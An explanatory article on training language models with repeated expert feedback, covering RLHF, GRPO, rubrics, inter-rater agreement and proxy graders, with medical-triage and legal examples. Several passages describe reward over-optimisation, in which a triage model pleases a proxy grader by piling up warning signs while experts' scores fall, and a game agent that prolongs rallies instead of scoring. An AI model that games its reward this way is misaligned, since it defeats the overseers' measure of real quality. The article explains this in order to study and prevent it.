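# Teaching AI models difficult judgements through repeated expert feedback, and checking that edge cases are covered

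## What an expert feedback loop is and why hard cases are a problem for it

An expert feedback loop teaches professional judgement to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Experts in a field judge the model's answers, and developers use those judgements to update the model or a second program that grades answers on the experts' behalf. The updated model then answers again, and the experts judge the new answers. Each pass through this cycle is called a round. Developers run such loops for medicine, law, finance and other work where a good answer takes trained judgement and a computer can't easily check it.

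Suppose a model advises patients how urgently to seek care. A parent writes that her four-year-old has had a fever since last night and asks whether to see a doctor. The model has to pick one of four levels of urgency: non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency. (Three physicians used these levels to label test cases in a study described in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.) In the first round, physicians grade a few hundred answers and find that the model sends nearly every feverish child to the emergency department. The developers retrain it on the grades. In the second round that fault has mostly gone, but now the model reassures the parent of a feverish six-week-old, who needs to go to hospital straight away. The physicians couldn't have seen this mistake in the first round, because the old model sent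 babies like this one to the emergency department too. Experts need to grade the model again after each update because the update changes which mistakes it makes, and grades on old answers are little help in judging the new ones.

OpenAI does something close to this. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the company says more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' outputs over 600,000 times, and that their work shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". By June the number of reviewed responses had passed 700,000, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), and the feedback was being turned into rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading an answer. These are the company's own figures, and OpenAI explains how responses are graded far better than how the models are updated. It presents the rubrics mainly as a way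 to measure responses. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) mentions "dedicated training" for health conversations without explaining it, and executives quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* said physicians help train the features as well as evaluate them.

### How a grade changes a model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. At that stage it doesn't really answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of prompting such a model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. A model with further training answers the same prompt in two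 concise sentences.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In its simplest form, developers collect good answers and adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more likely. For the triage model, doctors would write ideal replies and the model would learn to imitate them.

Reinforcement learning starts from scores instead. The model writes its own answer and receives a reward, which is a number for how good the answer was. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. This difference matters for triage because there are many acceptable ways to tell a parent to ring the surgery in the morning, and the model does not need to copy any particular one. The developers want to push it away from dangerous replies, and as Lambert points out, imitating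 good examples provides no such negative feedback.

One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows how the number does its work. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, used it to train a small model on open-ended medical questions. The model writes eight answers to the same question and each gets a reward. The algorithm then computes, for each answer,

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

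Suppose two of the eight triage answers are right and earn 1, while six are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.6 and each wrong one about −0.5. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

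In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgements. Lambert describes three steps in the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. First, the developers fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to train the language model with reinforcement learning, because people could not mark every answer it writes during training. An expert feedback loop usually follows this recipe but replaces ordinary raters with doctors or lawyers and repeats the last two steps many times.

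### Why a program cannot do the marking

In mathematics and programming, rewards are easy to compute because a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one or run its code against a set of tests. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives calculators and compilers as typical checkers and notes that open-ended medical questions have no equivalent. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the vast majority of real-world tasks cannot be checked this way. Ye and Benton (2026) call these tasks "fuzzy" in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*.

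Why is triage fuzzy, if the output is only one of four levels? Mostly because the level isn't the whole answer. Zhu and colleagues observe that medical replies can put the same content in different forms, can be correct but incomplete, and can contain one unsafe claim among useful ones. A reply that correctly tells a parent to have the child seen today, and then suggests aspirin for the fever, would pass any checker that read only the level. (Aspirin can cause a rare and dangerous illness in children.)

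Somebody who knows medicine has to read the reply and judge it on what the parent had said at the time, because a child's recovery doesn't show that the advice was good. Most children with a worrying sign recover whatever anyone tells the parents, so bad advice to wait would look fine nearly every time, and the developer would seldom hear about the exceptions.

### Who does the marking

Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, is one of these experts. CNN reporter Hadas Gold described her work in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* in February 2026. Chiao asks a model about situations from her decades of practice, sometimes in a patient's words (does a child with a cough or fever need a doctor?) and sometimes in the jargon of an intake form. When an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one. She works through Mercor, a company that recruits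 experts for AI developers. Its experts agree on a rubric with others in their field and grade answers against it, and the grades are used in further training. According to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS, experts also write clinical cases and legal questions difficult enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answer.

CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* put Mercor's average pay at $105 an hour, with up to $350 for psychiatry. It listed litigators, air traffic controllers and improv actors among the people developers want. Bloomberg has since found advertisements offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. But high pay doesn't guarantee that experts give their own judgement. A Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged in Mint's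 *Job seekers find a new source of income* that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

Pay at this level limits how much experts can mark. When Ye and Benton trained models directly on an expert's scores, strong gains took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. At five minutes an answer and $105 an hour, that would cost roughly $875,000 for a single training run. Their "expert" was a stronger language model standing in for a person, and the tasks were short stories and research plans, so the count for triage could be quite different. Still, a cost this large explains why developers often train a proxy grader, a model that imitates the experts' grades, and save the experts for checking and correcting it.

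### Rare, ambiguous and hard cases

If experts can review only a small share of the answers, it matters which ones they review, and the usual advice is to make sure they cover the "edge cases". That term conflates three properties, which a case can have separately or together.

A rare case is one that seldom comes up when people use the model, such as a parent asking about a fever in a child with no working spleen. Doctors treat this as an emergency because, without a spleen, a bacterial infection can kill within hours. A model that has learned from ordinary fevers and doesn't ask about medical history will give the usual advice for a fever.

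Rare cases can be easy. Very few parents write to say that their toddler has swallowed a button battery, but nearly all medical advice for this case is to go to hospital at once, and a model trained on that advice will very likely repeat it. A developer could fill a test set with rare but easy cases like this and learn almost nothing about where the model fails.

An ambiguous case is one on which competent experts disagree after seeing the same facts. Suppose a four-year-old is on the third day of a fever, drinking about half as much as usual but alert, and it is Friday evening. One paediatrician would see the child tonight and another would wait until morning. Neither has made a mistake, because they differ only in how they weigh a small chance of serious infection against a night in a waiting room. Training a model on the first doctor's grade alone would teach it to treat that doctor's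 caution as medical fact.

The condition about the same facts matters because much apparent disagreement comes from how the question is written. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which documents a language model for the assistant Alice AI, gives an example from building medical and legal tests. One expert wrote each question and its answer, a second answered it without seeing the first answer, and a third reviewed any disagreement. The process corrected the original in about 20% of cases, often because the wording was ambiguous or left out a condition. The experts wanted questions with a single right answer, so this figure doesn't estimate how often doctors really differ. If two doctors disagree about "my baby has a fever", adding the baby's age may settle it, but no added fact settles the Friday-evening case. In some fields the disagreement is fundamental. Mercor's chief executive,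 Brendan Foody, told Gold that the company had hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon to write jokes and rubrics, and had trouble because people find different things funny.

A hard case is one that the model, the experts or both often get wrong, so calling a case hard is only meaningful if we say who finds it hard. A teenager who is vomiting, very thirsty and exhausted may have diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. An emergency physician would suspect it quickly. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated its urgency in a published test, though it recognised stroke and anaphylaxis. On that evidence, the case was hard for the model but not for doctors. A tear in the wall of the aorta that feels like a pulled back muscle is hard for both.

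These properties require different work. If a model has seen too few children without spleens, more examples of them should help. For the Friday-evening fever, the experts first have to decide what range of advice they will accept, because until then more examples will only produce more disagreement.

### How 96% can mean two different things

Suppose the developers of the triage model test two versions on the same 1,000 questions. Judging by earlier versions' results, 950 are easy for the model and 50 are hard.

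| | Easy cases right (of 950) | Hard cases right (of 50) | All cases right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 945 (99.5%) | 15 (30%) | 960 (96%) |
| Model B | 920 (96.8%) | 40 (80%) | 960 (96%) |

Both models score 96% overall. Model B gets four in five of the hard cases right and model A gets fewer than one in three, but B makes 25 more mistakes on easy questions. If B's extra mistakes are unnecessary trips to the doctor and A's mistakes on hard cases are missed cases of ketoacidosis, most people would readily choose B, but the overall score gives no reason to prefer it.

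Hard cases have little effect on overall accuracy here, which is 0.95 times the accuracy on easy cases plus 0.05 times the accuracy on hard ones. A model that got every easy case right and every hard case wrong would still score 95%. If the developers spent a round raising model A's accuracy on hard cases from 30% to 50%, its overall score would rise by only one percentage point. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance differences in which questions were included could easily move the score by that much.

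Training can miss failures on hard cases for the same reason testing can. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which is an average over the training questions. If every right answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0, and the training questions come in the same mixture as the test, models A and B both have an average reward of 0.96, so the objective does not favour B. GRPO can make the problem worse. If model A gets those 35 hard questions wrong on all eight attempts, the rewards within each group of answers are identical, and the questions that most need teaching contribute no training signal. The experts may not notice either, since a physician who grades 100 answers drawn at random will see only about five hard cases.

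OpenAI compared GPT‑5.5 Instant with physicians by having both reply to what it calls representative health conversations. Across more than 3,500 reviewed responses, a separate panel rated the model's replies higher than the physicians'. That is good evidence about the typical conversation. But a representative sample contains rare and hard cases only in proportion to how often they occur, so a model like A or a model like B could have produced this result. OpenAI also reports that the panel found fewer missed red flags in the model's responses than in the physicians'. This is more relevant to hard cases, but a lower count across all conversations doesn't show how the model did on the few where a red flag was easy to miss.

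## Turning expert opinion into a standard that can be taught

Before physicians can grade the triage model, its developers have to decide what form a grade will take. For example, a reply might rightly tell a parent to have a feverish child seen today, but then suggest aspirin. A doctor could express the same opinion of this reply in several ways, and the developers would learn different things from each. She could score it 3 out of 10, compare it with another reply and pick the better one, check it against a list of criteria, write two sentences about why children shouldn't have aspirin, or correct the reply herself by removing the aspirin.

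### Five ways to record a judgement

| Form | What it captures | What it costs the expert | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Overall quality on one scale | Reading one reply and choosing a number | The reason for the number; one doctor's 6 may also be another's 8 |
| Preference | Which of two replies is better | Reading two replies and choosing one | How good either reply is, since both may be dangerous |
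| Rubric | Which requirements a reply meets | A lot of writing beforehand, then a check of every criterion | Anything the rubric's author didn't think of |
| Written critique | The fault and why it matters | A few minutes of writing per reply | Little, but somebody has to turn it into a number or a criterion before most training methods can use it |
| Corrected answer | One good reply in full | Usually the most writing per reply | Other acceptable replies, and how bad the original was |

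Developers can combine these forms. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide to making automatic graders, recommends that experts label 30 to 50 examples as pass or fail and write a rationale for each. If the automatic grader's labels later differ from the experts', developers can read the rationales to find out why.

Preferences need some mathematics before they are much use for training. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every reply a strength θ such that

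probability that experts prefer A to B = e^θ(A) ÷ (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B)).

If doctors prefer reply A to reply B three times out of four, A's strength has to exceed B's by ln 3, or about 1.1. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to both strengths changes nothing. Two replies that would both harm the child can therefore end up as far apart as two excellent ones. Disagreement among doctors is also lost. If they split evenly over whether to see the child with the Friday-evening fever that night or the next morning, both pieces of advice get the same strength, just as they would if every doctor had found them equally good and tossed a coin.

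A rubric keeps more of this information. It can be coarse or fine: *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score a few dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, from atomic ones, in which every criterion is a single yes-or-no statement. With atomic criteria the arithmetic is simple:

score = points for the criteria a reply meets ÷ total of all the positive points.

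Suppose a paediatrician gives 10 points for telling the parent to have the child seen today, 5 for asking how much the child is drinking, 5 for listing the signs of an emergency, and −10 for recommending aspirin. A reply that meets the first two criteria and recommends aspirin scores (10 + 5 − 10) ÷ 20 = 0.25. Without the aspirin it would score 0.75. The weights are also judgements, and they are easy to get wrong. If she had set the aspirin penalty at −3, the dangerous reply would score 0.60, and training on that rubric would favour it over a short, safe reply that only said to have the child seen today, which scores 0.50.

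### The same lawyers, two kinds of feedback

Developers rarely justify their choice between rubrics and preferences. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 51 lawyers and 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour.

They needed answers whose quality they knew in advance, so they had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write three versions of each piece of work, with instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. They couldn't use court results to measure quality, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. A lawyer scored the three versions on some tasks against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task, and compared the versions in pairs on others, but never did both on the same task. This produced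 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

The preferences matched the intended order much better than the rubric scores did. In single judgements, lawyers preferred the higher-quality version 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Chance would give 50%. Preferences were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric. When Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers who had judged a task, the gap widened. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for preferences and 0.15 for rubrics, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

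Most of the jump from 66.9% to 0.91 comes from pooling the lawyers' preferences, which work out to 17 for each pair of quality levels on each task. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each is right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. A developer with only one lawyer per comparison gets 67%. Pooling helped the rubrics much less, because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. The criteria mostly described things that the excellent and intermediate versions both did or both failed to do.

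A serious problem with the preferences, though, is that the higher-quality version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a lawyer who just picked the longer document would have looked nearly perfect. To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons, with the weaker version rewritten to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent version in 70.3% of these pairs, but now preferred it in 43.7%.

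The average of those two figures is 57.0%, which cancels out the effect of length if being longer helps a version as much as being shorter hurts it. On that assumption, the lawyers' advantage over chance falls from 20 points to 7, with a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13. This may understate the lawyers' advantage, because a longer version may contain more useful analysis. The follow-up covered only preferences, so it doesn't show whether the rubrics would have worked better on padded answers.

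The result is therefore weaker evidence for preferences than 0.91 against 0.15 suggests. It also covers only one set of rubrics, and better ones might have done better. Applying it to triage is harder still, because Yang and colleagues made all six dimensions better or worse together, whereas the aspirin reply is good advice with one dangerous sentence. A doctor comparing two long replies could easily prefer the more thorough one and miss that sentence, but a criterion about aspirin would make her look for it. Yang and colleagues did try mixed profiles, but only with AI graders. They suggest that experts could use a rubric as an aid while comparing answers, which seems a sensible way to get some of the benefits of both methods.

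### Writing criteria and checking them

Rubrics take a lot of work to write but are easy to reuse. Once doctors have agreed on the criteria, a language model can check thousands of replies against them. This only works if the criteria are right and different readers interpret them the same way.

HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example. Physicians wrote its criteria and a language model applies them. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI also had physicians judge whether particular replies met particular criteria, usually with two physicians per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 29,511 of these cases, judged by 186 physicians, and finds disagreement in 22.5% of them. The rate was 30.0% for criteria about seeking more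 context and 25.8% for those about emergency referrals, and the triage model has to do both well. The physicians saw the same reply and the same written criterion, so a written standard doesn't remove disagreement. However, the data cover only 34 criteria, and the rate could be higher or lower for the rest.

PRBench, a set of 1,100 finance and law tasks from the company Scale AI, shows what writing a careful rubric involves. Its 182 professionals wrote questions that they or their clients would actually ask, then wrote between 10 and 30 criteria for each one. They first assigned each criterion one of six levels of importance, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then picked an exact weight within that level, which reduces arbitrary differences between one person's 6 and another's 9. Some criteria take points away, for instance for discussing an irrelevant section of the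 US tax code. A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and an automatic check looked for criteria that broke the project's rules, such as by combining two requirements or leaving out information the grader would need.

Finally, other experts marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and they agreed 93.9% of the time. This suggests that the criteria contain few obvious mistakes, but it is easy to agree with a criterion that looks reasonable, and a reviewer who checks a list item by item may not notice what is missing.

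Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, spent more effort on finding and repairing weak rubrics. Their test consists of open-ended questions on Chinese law. Before writing any rubrics, the legal experts agreed on standards for eight recurring situations, such as missing facts, urgent procedural deadlines and unsettled law, so that different experts would treat each one the same way. Three experts worked separately on each question, and a review combined their criteria into one rubric. This cost $44 to $74 per expert per question and about $154,000 in total.

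Then they tested the rubrics on three Qwen3 models of very different sizes. A larger model should generally give better legal answers than a much smaller one, so a rubric was suspect if the small model outscored the large one or all three scored about the same. An AI tool looked for the fault, typically a vague or overly broad criterion, and proposed a fix, which legal experts had to approve. If a rubric still couldn't separate good answers from bad, Chen and colleagues dropped the question. They had annotated 872 questions, and the finished test has 649.

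This is a clever way to find bad criteria, but it can also throw out good questions. If a question is so difficult that all three models miss the point, they will score about the same even with a perfect rubric, and the question may be dropped. Chen and colleagues tried to separate faults in rubrics from errors by models, and many difficult questions survived. On 117 of the 649, none of the 18 models they tested reached 75% of the available points. Still, anyone who copies the method should check the dropped questions by hand.

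The same caution applies to rubrics that a model writes. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Handshake AI that drafts five rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then has a model write deliberately poor answers, looks for flaws in them that the rubric misses, and turns those flaws into new criteria. Finally, it removes any criterion that the weak model's answers pass clearly more often than the strong model's. The company reports that the resulting rubrics rank answers 9% closer to the ranking from expert-written rubrics than the best rival automatic method does.

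That last step relies on the strong model being better in every respect. But a stronger triage model might write fuller replies and therefore recommend drugs more often. The weak model would then pass the criterion "Does not recommend aspirin" more often than the strong one, and the system would delete that criterion. Experts would catch this with little effort by reviewing the deleted criteria.

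### Why the criteria change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) found that people often don't know what they want before they see what the model does, although all of these methods assume that experts do. Their tool, EvalGen, suggests criteria, generates automatic graders for them, has a person grade some outputs, and keeps the graders that match the person's grades. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs a person had seen. The paper introduced the term "criteria drift" for this.

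Drift could easily arise in triage. Suppose a paediatrician writes a sensible rubric for replies about fever. Twenty replies in, the model advises a parent to give ibuprofen and seek help only if the temperature stays up. She thinks this is bad advice, because a child with a serious infection may also cool down after ibuprofen. She hadn't written a criterion against it because no colleague of hers would say such a thing, so she adds one. Her earlier grades are now out of date, because some of those replies may contain the same advice and she wasn't looking for it.

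A second reason for working in rounds is that experts can't write a complete standard at the start. Part of the standard responds to mistakes they haven't seen yet, and each update brings new ones. A developer who never revised the first rubric would keep training the model to a standard that covered only the mistakes the experts had anticipated.

Drift makes progress harder to measure, though. If the model scores 80% in round one and 74% in round two, it may have got worse, or the experts may have become stricter. The experts can find out by recording which version of the rubric they used for each grade and regrading a sample of the old replies with the new version. If the round-one model scores 65% under the new rubric, 74% is an improvement.

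Some changes in grading are just inconsistency. Chrome for Developers suggests a simple check for teams with a single expert, in which she relabels a random 10% of the data a week later without seeing her first labels. If a grade has changed and she can name the criterion behind the change, the rubric needs an update; otherwise, the grade was unreliable to begin with. Shankar and colleagues observed people using a software tool, so their work doesn't show how often drift alters the grades of doctors or lawyers.

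### Measuring agreement with kappa

Developers need some way to tell whether a standard is clear enough to teach. The obvious measure is the share of answers on which two experts give the same grade, but that share can be high by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two doctors each grade the same 100 replies.

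| | Doctor B: acceptable | Doctor B: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: acceptable | 85 | 5 |
| Doctor A: unacceptable | 5 | 5 |

The two doctors agree on 90 of the 100 replies, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each doctor calls 90% of replies acceptable. If they had graded at random at those rates, both would have said "acceptable" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "unacceptable" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

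The figure is low even though the doctors agreed on nine replies out of ten, because almost all of that agreement was about replies that were plainly fine. Of the 15 replies that at least one doctor objected to, both objected to only 5. They therefore agreed a third of the time on which replies were bad, which is the question that matters most for safety.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of acceptable and unacceptable replies. If the doctors had agreed on 45 acceptable and 45 unacceptable replies and split the other 10 evenly, observed agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. So a kappa means little unless the developers also report how many of the replies were unacceptable.

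Chrome for Developers recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 before a team relies on a rubric. Even careful professional rubrics can fall short of that. When two experts applied PRBench's criteria to the same replies, their average kappa was 0.589, although reviewers had endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. Professionals can accept a rule and still disagree about whether an answer satisfies it. HealthBench's kappa can be roughly estimated from its disagreement rate. Two physicians judged nearly every case and 77% of judgements were passes, so chance agreement would be about 0.65 and kappa only about 0.36.

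Akyürek and colleagues found that the model they chose as a grader reached an average kappa of 0.603 with the experts, about as high as the experts reached with each other. That supports using a model for most of the grading, but it doesn't show that the model is reliable on replies the experts disagreed about, because those replies had no agreed grade to compare it with.

A very high kappa should also make developers suspicious. Chrome for Developers calls anything above 0.81 "almost too good to be true" and advises checking whether the task is too easy or the experts are oversimplifying. For example, doctors would agree almost perfectly if the sample contained only obvious cases, such as mild colds and swallowed button batteries.

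Oversimplifying is harder to notice. Suppose doctors disagree about the criterion "gives the right level of urgency". Replacing it with "mentions seeing a doctor" would raise kappa sharply, because anyone can check for a mention. But the criterion would no longer require the judgement that the developers were paying the doctors for. A team that keeps rewriting its rubric until kappa reaches a target could easily do this by accident.

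### What to do when experts still disagree

Some disagreements go away when somebody adds a missing fact or rewrites a vague criterion, so it makes sense to try that first. Developers can discard the cases that remain, take a vote on them, adjudicate them (settle them by discussion or a senior decision), or keep them and mark them as contested.

The simplest option is to discard cases on which the judges disagree, and Shopify has described doing this with AI judges instead of experts. Its assistant for shop owners turns requests in plain English into database queries. When asked to find customers who are doctors, it wrote a query that returned nobody, when it should have said that Shopify doesn't record occupations. To teach the model to refuse such requests, Shopify began with about 1,200 requests that annotators had labelled and used them to calibrate four language models. The four models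 then judged a much larger collection of real requests. A label changed only if all four agreed on both the verdict and the reasoning, and the pipeline dropped requests on which they disagreed.

Compared with simply merging the two sets of data, this raised the pass rate on Shopify's own test from 76.2% to 79.8%, so clean labels do help. But Shopify acknowledges that the filter reduces coverage (the share of real-world input types that the training data includes) and removes "edge cases where even the best models disagree". Shopify advises having a person decide when the four judges can't. Otherwise, the model gets no training on the requests where it needs it most.

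Discarding the cases that experts disagree on also inflates a model's score on a test set. Suppose doctors grade 1,000 triage cases and the developers drop the 200 on which the doctors disagree. If the model gets 760 of the remaining 800 right, its published accuracy would be 95%. If it would have got half of the dropped cases right, its accuracy on the original set would be 860 out of 1,000, or 86%.

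That calculation assumes the dropped cases have right answers, and many do. One doctor may have misread the age, or missed a sign that the other saw. Other cases are ambiguous and have no single correct answer, so 86% isn't quite the true figure either. But 95% is misleading, because parents will keep asking about these cases.

Voting takes little work and keeps every case, since three doctors always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question. If each doctor is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy on cases that each doctor is more likely to get wrong than right. Suppose a patient's back pain comes from a tear in the aorta, and each doctor independently has only a 30% chance of spotting it. The majority will then be right about 22% of the time, which is worse than asking one doctor.

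Adjudication gives the doctor in the minority a chance to explain her grade. The classic example is the grading of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Graders look for tiny features in a photograph, such as microaneurysms, which are small bulges in blood vessels. If only one of three graders sees a microaneurysm, she loses a majority vote, but in a discussion she can point to it on the image. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, noted that specialists generally accepted adjudication to full consensus as the best reference standard, though few people had compared it with the alternatives. They studied how different ways of settling disagreements affected a model trained on the grades, and their final model performed on par with individual U.S. eye doctors.

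That evidence is old, and it comes from a task that suits adjudication unusually well, because a microaneurysm is either there or it isn't, and anyone can look again. The Friday-evening case has nothing comparable to check. If a senior paediatrician overrules a junior colleague there, the record will show a consensus that may only reflect seniority. Adjudication also requires several specialists to spend time on one case.

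For cases like that one, it is more honest to keep the disagreement. The doctors could agree to accept both "see a doctor tonight" and "see a doctor tomorrow morning, and go sooner if she stops drinking", and to mark down a reply that tells the parent to call an ambulance or not to worry. The model still learns which answers are unacceptable. The test can count either acceptable answer as right, and the developers can report contested cases separately.

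Developers shouldn't mark a case as contested just because the doctors split. Suppose a case is clear, but each of three doctors has an independent 10% chance of grading it wrongly. The chance that all three give the same grade is 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%, so the doctors would split on 27% of clear cases. If developers treated every split as a real disagreement, they would teach the model to tolerate many plain mistakes. It is safer to adjudicate first, with each doctor seeing the others' reasons, and to label a case "contested" only if they still disagree.

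## Running the rounds of training and feedback

Even after doctors agree on a standard, they don't have time to apply it to every answer that a model writes during training, so a proxy grader does most of the scoring. Developers commonly make this grader either by giving an existing language model a rubric or some graded examples in its prompt (the text it receives before it answers), or by fine-tuning a model on the experts' grades.

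### Why a proxy grader stops working

Suppose the triage model's first replies to parents list between zero and five warning signs, and the doctors prefer replies that list more. A proxy grader trained on these judgements will score replies higher the more signs they list. At first its scores agree with the doctors', and the model improves. But training keeps rewarding longer lists, and eventually the model lists 25 warning signs and buries the advice to go to hospital tonight in the middle. The proxy grader's scores are now higher than ever while the doctors' scores are falling, which is called over-optimisation.

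Ye and Benton give an approximation that helps to explain when it begins. For one small step of training,

change in the average expert score ≈ step size × average of (expert score × proxy advantage).

The proxy advantage is GRPO's advantage computed from the proxy grader's scores, and the average is taken over the model's current answers. Suppose that early in training the model writes one reply with five warning signs, which the doctors score 8 out of 10, and one with a single sign, which they score 5. If the proxy grader's scores give these replies advantages of +1 and −1, the average is (8 − 5) ÷ 2 = +1.5, so training raises the doctors' scores. Later, the grader is the same but the replies have changed, and the model writes one with 25 signs, which the doctors score 4, and one with eight, which they score 7. The longer list still gets the higher proxy score, so the advantages are again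 +1 and −1, the average is (4 − 7) ÷ 2 = −1.5, and training now lowers the doctors' scores.

This is why the doctors need to grade replies from the current model. Another thousand grades on first-round replies would only confirm that five warning signs are better than one. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes a general version of this problem. The initial model's answers mostly deserve low scores, so a reward model trained only on them may score better answers unreliably.

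Developers can delay over-optimisation by penalising the model for moving away from where it started. The usual formula is

reward = proxy score − β × log(probability of the answer under the current model ÷ its probability under the starting model),

where β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that the starting model would hardly ever have written then needs a much higher proxy score to be worth writing. But the penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones, so a large β also holds back improvements that the doctors want. A small one may not be enough. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a very small penalty, and their models' true scores still collapsed when they trained for too long on a single round of feedback.

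### Where the rounds came from

The idea of collecting feedback during training is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, which covered less than 1% of what the programs did, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. In a test using simulated choices, when all the comparisons were collected at the start, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on and on. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to Anthropic's chat models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Roughly once a week, they updated the reward model and the assistant, then had crowdworkers talk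 to the new assistant and compare its replies. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the developers of Llama 2, Meta's language model, also typically worked in weekly rounds. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers preferred the assistants trained this way, but they had mostly been left to decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, so the result doesn't show that the method can teach a professional standard.

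### A round step by step

Ye and Benton designed their procedure for work that an expert can judge but doesn't have time to judge in bulk. They tested it on two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model from Anthropic, read a proposal for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment. The model that wrote the answers also served as the first proxy grader, using a grading prompt. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert, writing a long critique of each answer and then scoring the answer out of 100.

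With the story task and a proxy grader that works from a rubric, the procedure runs like this:

1. The current model writes new stories, and the expert critiques and scores them.
2. A strong language model compares the expert's critiques of ten stories with the proxy grader's and writes a rubric to bring the grader closer to the expert. It does this 20 times. Ye and Benton keep the three rubrics whose scores best match the expert's on 800 other graded stories.
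3. The model trains for 50 steps on the average score from these three rubrics. Each step uses eight stories on each of eight topics.
4. The expert grades 100 new stories.
5. If the expert's average score has held up, the model trains for another 50 steps. If the score has fallen by a standard deviation or more, training stops and the procedure returns to the first step.

Most of the expert's work therefore goes into choosing rubrics and checking the model. Ye and Benton check the model often because they found over-optimisation hard to undo.

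In the fine-tuning version, the proxy grader learns to reproduce the expert's full critiques and scores instead of using rubrics, starting with thousands of examples. Ye and Benton then update it at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps rather than waiting for the expert's scores to fall, because the fine-tuned graders held up better during training.

### How much of the expert's teaching survives

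To compare methods, Ye and Benton use performance gap recovered, which is

(achieved score − baseline score) ÷ (maximum score − baseline score).

The baseline is the model's score before training, and the maximum is its score after training in which the expert scores every answer. That training raised the expert's average score by 39 points on stories and 18 on experiment plans, so a story model that gained 13 points would have recovered a third of the gap. The maximum is partly a judgement call, because the models' outputs eventually all became alike and Ye and Benton chose by hand where to stop.

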